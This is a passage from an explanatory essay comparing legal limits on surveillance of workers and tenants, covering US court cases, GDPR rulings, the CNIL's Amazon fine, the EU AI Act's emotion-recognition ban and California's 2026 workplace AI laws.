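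New York's highest court set that kind of limit in 2013. State investigators who suspected a labour department official, Michael Cunningham, of falsifying his hours had hidden a GPS tracker on his personal car. The court accepted that they needed no warrant to check his working time, but it ruled the search unreasonable because the device also tracked him in the evenings, at weekends and on a family holiday. The same reasoning would count against a city that gave a caseworker a phone and tracked it all night.

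### Private landlords and employers

The Fourth Amendment covers private landlords and employers only when they act for the government. If police ask a landlord to install a microphone to catch a drug dealer, the landlord becomes their agent and the recording is a search. If he installs it for his own reasons, the recording is not a Fourth Amendment search, although he may be breaking the wiretap laws.

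Monitoring in subsidised housing can be either government or private action. A tenant of a privately owned, mixed-income development in Chicago challenged its compulsory drug tests, and the ACLU complaint cites an early ruling in his case on coerced consent. But in 2015 the federal appeals court rejected his claim because the owner, not the housing authority, had required the tests. Terri King's building in Concord belongs to a nonprofit corporation, so the authority there could make a similar argument, though a weaker one because it manages the building and its own staff installed the monitors.

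California's constitution gives private tenants and workers more privacy protection. In 1972 voters added privacy to its list of inalienable rights, and in *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994) the state's supreme court held that private organisations must respect it too. Someone who sues must show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion, and the defendant may argue that it had a good enough reason. The athletes in *Hill* lost their challenge to drug tests, partly because people who play organised sport expect less privacy.

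Workers can lose under this right even when their employer hides a camera. The director of a California children's home suspected that somebody was using an office computer at night to view pornography, so he hid a camera in the office, which two women shared by day. It never recorded the women. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), the state's supreme court found that the director had intruded on their privacy, but not seriously enough to make the home liable, because he had a legitimate aim and had limited the camera's use.

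A landlord who logs every tenant's comings and goings for years would find it harder to argue that his monitoring was so limited. Tenants of a private company such as Equity Residential could therefore have a reasonable claim under this right, although a judge would probably find that ticking a consent box reduced the privacy they could expect.

New Hampshire's 2018 amendment, Article 2-b, is broader in a different way. It declares a right "to live free from governmental intrusion in private or personal information". The ACLU and its co-counsel cite an affidavit on the amendment's history to argue that its framers meant "intrusion" to cover observing, collecting, keeping and using information. On their reading, the government must show a compelling interest and prove that the intrusion is necessary, which is a much harder test to meet than the balancing in Naperville. Preventing smoke from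 reaching a neighbour with asthma might pass, but a motion log that the authority says it never used could hardly be necessary. No court has yet ruled on that reading in the Concord case. Article 2-b also restrains only government, so a private landlord could install the same monitors without violating it.

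## Laws that limit monitoring whatever people have signed

Ordinary legislation covers many of the private landlords and employers that Article 2-b does not, and some of it applies even when a tenant has signed an addendum or a worker has accepted a monitoring policy.

| Kind of rule | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Where it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing test (GDPR) | Almost any use of personal data | Privacy regulators and courts | The employer or landlord does the first weighing |
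| Ban (emotion recognition at work) | A use on the list | Labour or AI regulators | Uses just outside the definition |
| Human review (California's SB 947) | Discipline or dismissal based mainly on software | The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Pay and shifts, and reviewers who simply agree with the software |
| Joint decision (German works councils) | Technology that can monitor staff | The council, through conciliation and labour courts | Firms with no council |
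| Access and correction | A request from the person recorded | Privacy regulators and courts | People who don't know that a record exists |

### Two European cases on watching staff

Monitoring is proportionate if it serves a legitimate aim, is necessary for that aim, and does not burden the person too much. Employers in the EU must meet this test under the GDPR when they rely on a legitimate interest as their legal basis for monitoring. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence in 46 countries, also requires proportionality. The European Court of Human Rights only hears complaints against governments, so a worker in a private firm has to argue that the national courts failed to protect them.

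Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, showed him a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée and his brother, and dismissed him.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the court ruled for him by 11 votes to six. He had signed the company's rules, but they banned personal use without mentioning that managers might read messages. The judges held that the Romanian courts should have asked:

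- whether he knew in advance that the company would monitor him, and how
- how much it read, and for how long
- what reason it had for reading the content
- whether a gentler method would have worked
- what happened to him as a result

In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights voted 14 to three to reject a privacy claim from five workers at a supermarket near Barcelona. Their manager had found that stock worth thousands of euros was going missing every month. He told staff about the visible cameras he put up at the exits but not about the hidden ones over the tills. Within ten days the hidden cameras had filmed staff stealing or helping others to steal, and the supermarket dismissed 14 people, including the five.

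Both employers monitored staff for about a week, and the supermarket was more secretive. But it had solid grounds to suspect serious theft, filmed an area open to customers and showed the footage to few people. The judges warned that a slight suspicion of wrongdoing would not be enough to justify hidden cameras. Most bossware would be hard to justify under this ruling, because it runs indefinitely on staff whom nobody suspects.

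This protection is also slow. Bărbulescu won ten years after he lost his job, and the court awarded him only his costs.

### Amazon's scanners

Regulators can act faster than judges, and without waiting for a worker to be dismissed. In December 2023 France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, fined the company that runs Amazon's French warehouses €32 million. It objected to the company storing scanner data for 31 days and to three measures, which flagged workers for scanning an item within 1.25 seconds of the last, for scanner pauses of one to ten minutes, and for pauses of ten minutes or more.

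The CNIL accepted that Amazon had a legitimate interest in safety, quality and running a busy warehouse. Applying the necessity step, it objected that workers might have to justify every short pause, and that supervisors could manage with less detail, such as weekly totals. For example, a supervisor can work out which packers need training without knowing that one of them stopped for four minutes.

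Amazon disputed the findings and appealed. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, appears to have cut the fine to €15 million in December 2025. Even that would be a serious cost for a warehouse operator, but it would matter much less to the Amazon group.

### Testing a webcam photograph every three minutes

Suppose a European company photographs each remote worker by webcam about every three minutes, using the system that Glennis Von Sander-Timinski describes in her New Jersey lawsuit. The company does this to keep strangers from seeing the patients' records that its staff handle.

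1. **Aim.** Protecting patients' records is a legitimate aim, and a specific one. "Making sure people are working" would be weaker, because the company can look at the work.
2. **Effectiveness.** A visitor who reads the screen for 20 seconds has about a one in nine chance of being there when the camera takes a picture. The photographs would catch someone who sits in for the worker all morning but miss most brief glances.
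3. **Necessity.** The company could lock the screen after a short pause, ask for a second proof of identity at login, and log who opens which record. These measures would protect the records better and photograph nobody.
4. **Cost to the worker.** At 160 photographs a day, the company would take 36,800 a year of one person in her own home, along with anyone who walked past.
5. **Safeguards.** Clear notice, quick deletion and a short list of viewers would all reduce the harm, but they can't make an unnecessary system necessary.

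The system probably fails at the third step. The result could change if the company had good reason to suspect that one worker's brother was doing her job. A check on that worker for a few days would be more like the supermarket's cameras.

A Dutch court decided a similar case in 2022. Chetu, a Florida software company, dismissed a remote worker in the Netherlands who refused to leave his webcam on for nine hours a day. He said he was already sharing his screen. The court found the dismissal unjustified, treated the demand as a breach of his right to private life, and awarded him roughly €75,000. In New Jersey, Von Sander-Timinski has to rely on disability law.

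French regulators fined a small property company €40,000, partly because its software took regular screenshots and counted minutes without keyboard or mouse activity as time not worked.

A balancing test can cover devices that legislators did not foresee. Its weakness is that the employer applies it first, usually in private. The GDPR requires a written impact assessment for high-risk monitoring, but staff rarely see the assessment, and many never complain to a regulator.

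### Europe's ban on emotion recognition at work

The EU's AI Act bans software that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and employers and schools cannot justify a banned system by weighing their interests against people's privacy. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

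The ban on inferring workers' emotions applies to biometric data, such as a voice or a facial expression, but not to the words somebody writes. A call centre in Dublin therefore can't score how cheerful an agent sounds, but it can probably score how cheerful her emails are. The European Commission's guidance treats tiredness and pain as physical states, so a camera that warns a lorry driver who is nodding off is still legal. Under the guidance, the ban also doesn't cover software that detects customers' emotions, so a firm could learn a good deal about an agent from a graph showing that her callers get angrier as they talk to her.

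AI that evaluates workers' performance or influences promotion and dismissal is legal but "high-risk" under the act. Employers will have to tell workers before they use it, assign a competent person to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and they are now expected to begin on 2 December 2027. Until then, workers who want to challenge a performance score have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national labour law.

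### California's three laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883, AB 1331 and SB 947 on 30 September 2026, together with a fourth law on layoff notices. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), published by the governor, presents them as the first protections of their kind in the country. According to HR Dive, Newsom vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025 because its "unfocused notification requirements" would cover even innocuous tools. Successive versions published by the news organisation CalMatters show that the laws he signed are much narrower than the bills as first written.

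| Law | Starts | What legislators removed |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1883 | 1 January 2027 | Limits on face recognition and gait analysis, and on inferring religion or disability |
| AB 1331 | 1 January 2027 | Limits on monitoring in break rooms and outside working hours |
| SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | A ban on using predictions of behaviour in job decisions, and cover for contractors |

AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotional states or collect neural data (measurements of the nervous system). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), doesn't limit the ban to biometric data, so it appears to cover software that infers moods from emails, which the European ban leaves out.

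The safety exception is badly drafted. The law doesn't prohibit a surveillance tool used "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. An employer could read this as permission to infer emotions whenever safety is the reason. According to the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version allowed safety tools only if they made no inferences about emotion. Workers' lawyers will argue that the final text means the same. Brainwave headbands like the ones an Australian mining firm uses to guard against fatigue would be an obvious test case.

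Employers can face a penalty of up to $500 for each violation, but the law doesn't define a violation. If 20 call-centre agents take 40 calls each and the software illegally scores every call for emotion, one day could cost the employer $10,000 or $400,000, depending on whether officials count agents or calls. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that legislators removed an express right for employees to sue. The final text still mentions employees recovering a penalty, and a court will probably have to decide what that means.

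California's AB 1331 began in 2025 as a broad limit on surveillance. It would have covered break rooms, cafeterias and, unless "strictly necessary", workers' homes and cars, according to *The 3 Biggest Concerns for California Employers About Sweeping Employee Surveillance Bill* (2025) by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. The law that passed covers workplace bathrooms. California already banned audio and video recording there, so the main changes are that the law also bans other tracking and generally lets workers leave devices outside.

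An employer may still use its tools to check when somebody enters and leaves even a bathroom, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026). A manager can learn that a packer spent seven minutes in the bathroom at 10:02 and nine minutes there at 11:40, which is most of what they would need to penalise long breaks. The original bill would also have protected remote workers from some monitoring at home. That protection was removed, so somebody in Von Sander-Timinski's position is no better off in California.

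**SB 947** stops employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies mainly on one, a person must check the result against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews, and the employer can't use a result that the reviewer can't confirm. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied mainly on the system and, if asked, describe the data about them that the system used, according to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

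Suppose a scanner log shows that a packer was idle for 40 minutes, and software recommends a warning. If her supervisor opens the same log and approves the warning, he has probably satisfied the law, even if he never asked whether the scanner's battery was flat. An earlier version of the law, shown in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have required "an independent investigation", so he would have had to speak to her or check the scanner.

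The GDPR gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to face purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber over drivers whose accounts it had closed for alleged fraud, because the staff involved had done little more than go along with the software. California's courts could take a similar view of a reviewer who approves 200 warnings in an afternoon.

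SB 947 helps workers a good deal by shifting the burden of proof. Once it is established in a case that software played a part in the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules, so the worker wouldn't have to work out how the program operates. But under the final text, only public officials, such as the state's Labor Commissioner or a district attorney, can bring these cases, and the fine is $500 per violation.

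The law also bars employers from using automated systems to infer a protected status, such as religion or disability, or to predict and penalise workers' use of their legal rights. The review and notice rules apply only to discipline and dismissal, though, so a firm could still cut an agent's bonus because of a call score without anyone reviewing the call.

### Notice, negotiation and access

Some laws let employers choose a monitoring system but regulate how they introduce it. Laws in New York, Connecticut and Delaware do little more than require private employers to notify staff about electronic monitoring. A worker in New York learns that her employer may record her screen, but the notice doesn't give her the right to refuse.

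Michigan's proposed Responsible AI Security for Employees (RAISE) Act would go much further. State Representative Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democrat, announced it with union representatives in February 2026. Employers would have to give written notice, obtain consent and let staff refuse some kinds of tracking. Workers could challenge AI assessments, and employers couldn't use automated tools to set wages or decide on discipline, according to TechRepublic's *Michigan's New Bill Takes Aim at AI Employee Surveillance*. The bill would ban the sale of workers' data and cap retention at three years. It would also require employers to publish an impact assessment before they start monitoring, and they couldn't penalise workers who opt out, according to BillTrack50, which tracks legislation.

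The penalty-free opt-out is the most valuable part. The published assessment would also let outsiders check claims that employers now make in private.

Michigan's House Bill 5579 does not appear to have become law (MichiganVotes, *2026 House Bill 5579*, 2026). Its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it in 2027, because Republicans hold the majority in the state House and unfinished bills lapse when the two-year session closes at the end of December.

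German employers need the works council's agreement to introduce monitoring technology, and a court can order them to stop using it if they don't have that agreement. Michigan's workers would not get this power to block monitoring technology even under the RAISE Act. Judges interpret the German rule broadly, so it covers systems that can monitor staff even if the employer wants them for something else. Since 2021, councils that have to assess AI have also had the right to bring in an outside expert.

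But a works council exists only where staff have elected one, and well over half of private-sector workers in Germany have none. Even where there is a council, it can block a technology as a form of monitoring only if the technology gives the employer information about staff. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to let a council block the use of ChatGPT at a firm whose staff used it through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they typed.

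People also need to see their records before they can dispute them. Under the GDPR, workers and tenants have the right to get a copy of their data, normally within a month, and to have errors corrected. California gives both groups similar rights against larger businesses. A wrong start date is fairly easy to correct, but a score for "engagement" is an opinion produced by software, and an employer may insist that it has recorded the opinion accurately. It is also hard to dispute records that are left out. When Adrian Phua requested his data from SmartRent, he received his name and address but no lock records, and a person can't ask for missing records without knowing that they exist.

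### What protects tenants

On one day in September, California gained four laws on AI at work but none on AI in rented homes. From January, an employer may not use AI to infer whether a call-centre agent working from her flat is depressed. The new laws do not stop her landlord from trying to do so with a microphone in the lobby or the thermostat on her wall. The EU's ban also leaves out homes, though it covers workplaces and schools.

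Unions are probably the main reason workers have more of these protections than tenants. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both Senate bills, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), and union representatives stood beside Tsernoglou in Michigan. Workers also have a state official, the Labor Commissioner, who already enforces employment law. Tenants have fewer organisations that can pay for lobbyists, and seldom have a comparable official. Members of Congress have introduced bills since 2019 to ban face recognition in federally funded housing, but none has passed.

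American tenants have to assemble their protection from several sources:

- **Local and state rules on particular devices.** New York City regulates keyless entry, Illinois regulates biometric data, and California limits compulsory electronic keys. None of these would cover a sensor that measures sound and motion.
- **Rules on entry.** Landlords in many states must give notice before they come in. A tenant could argue that a device inside the flat is a continuous visit, but these laws are about people at the door, and judges may not agree.
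- **Eavesdropping laws.** They protect conversations but not decibel readings or lock logs.
- **Privacy claims in court.** A tenant can sue a landlord for an intrusion that a reasonable person would find highly offensive.

An example of the last kind is *Hamberger v. Eastman* (1964), a New Hampshire case in which a married couple discovered that their landlord had hidden a listening device in their bedroom. The state's supreme court allowed them to sue and held that they didn't have to show that anyone had listened. The ruling covers private landlords, but a tenant with a Minut monitor would have a weaker case, because a visible box that stores decibel levels is much less shocking than a hidden microphone by the bed.

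General privacy laws help some tenants more than they help workers. About 20 states have consumer privacy laws, and nearly all except California's exclude people in their role as employees. But the laws also exclude small businesses and public bodies. New Hampshire's applies mainly to organisations that handle data on at least 35,000 people a year, and Concord's housing authority would be exempt as a public body whatever its size. From January 2027, California will require larger businesses to give notice, and often an opt-out, when software replaces human judgement in important decisions about housing. These rules probably wouldn't cover a landlord whose manager makes a genuine decision about each eviction.

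European tenants can use the same weighing test as workers. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case from Bucharest, where a resident objected to cameras that his apartment block's owners' association had put in the entrance hall and lift after thefts and repeated vandalism. The judges said the association could film without his consent if it had a real problem and no less intrusive solution, and they noted that an earlier entry system with magnetic cards had failed. They also suggested asking whether the cameras needed to run all day. A motion log from a living room, kept for no stated purpose, would fail the first step of this test.

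### The objections

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The law has no exemption for small firms, and a café with eight staff may not know that it has an "automated decision system". Attendance software that automatically issues warnings counts as one, according to California Employment Law Report's *2027's potential new employment laws are sitting on Governor Newsom's desk* (2026), which is written for employers.

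The review itself seems to take little time. If a warehouse with 500 workers issues 30 software-prompted warnings a month and each takes 20 minutes to check, a supervisor spends ten hours a month on them. An employer that can't spare 20 minutes to check a warning has a poor case for disciplining the worker. A small firm may spend more on finding out which tools the law covers than on the reviews, and state officials could make this easier by publishing a short list of examples.

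Safety is a better objection. Under the final version of AB 1883, a farm can still track tractors, count boxes picked and warn a worker whose body temperature is too high, but it can't use AI to guess whether he is angry. The law doesn't severely restrain safety and management tools, including productivity monitoring, though the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) described the bill as "severely restraining" them. It is disputed whether the law covers a few tools, such as the brainwave headbands, and legislators could settle this by naming fatigue detection as a permitted use.

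Landlords could make a similar point about leaks, fires and smoke. A general rule against sensors in homes would be a mistake, because a leak sensor reveals almost nothing and can prevent damage to the flat below. AB 1331 offers a model, since its definition of a surveillance tool excludes smoke and carbon monoxide detectors. A tenants' law could similarly exempt devices that only send warnings of danger, and require landlords to justify any device that also logs movement or sound.

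The hardest objection to answer is that the definitions are vague. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by lawyers who act for employers, objects that SB 947 defines automated systems very broadly. AB 1883 doesn't define an emotional state. Software that checks whether an agent said "I'm sorry for your loss" is only checking words, but scoring whether she sounded sorry means inferring an emotion. Many products combine the two in a single "empathy" score, so their buyers won't know whether AB 1883 covers them.

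Vendors can escape a narrow definition by renaming a product, and "engagement" would soon replace "emotion" in their brochures. AB 1331 is clear about bathrooms but changes very little. It would probably be better to keep the broad wording, publish worked examples before the law takes effect, and let firms that followed the examples in good faith correct a mistake before they pay a penalty. Employers would still face some uncertainty over new products, but they can ask the vendor what the software measures, which an agent who receives the score usually can't.
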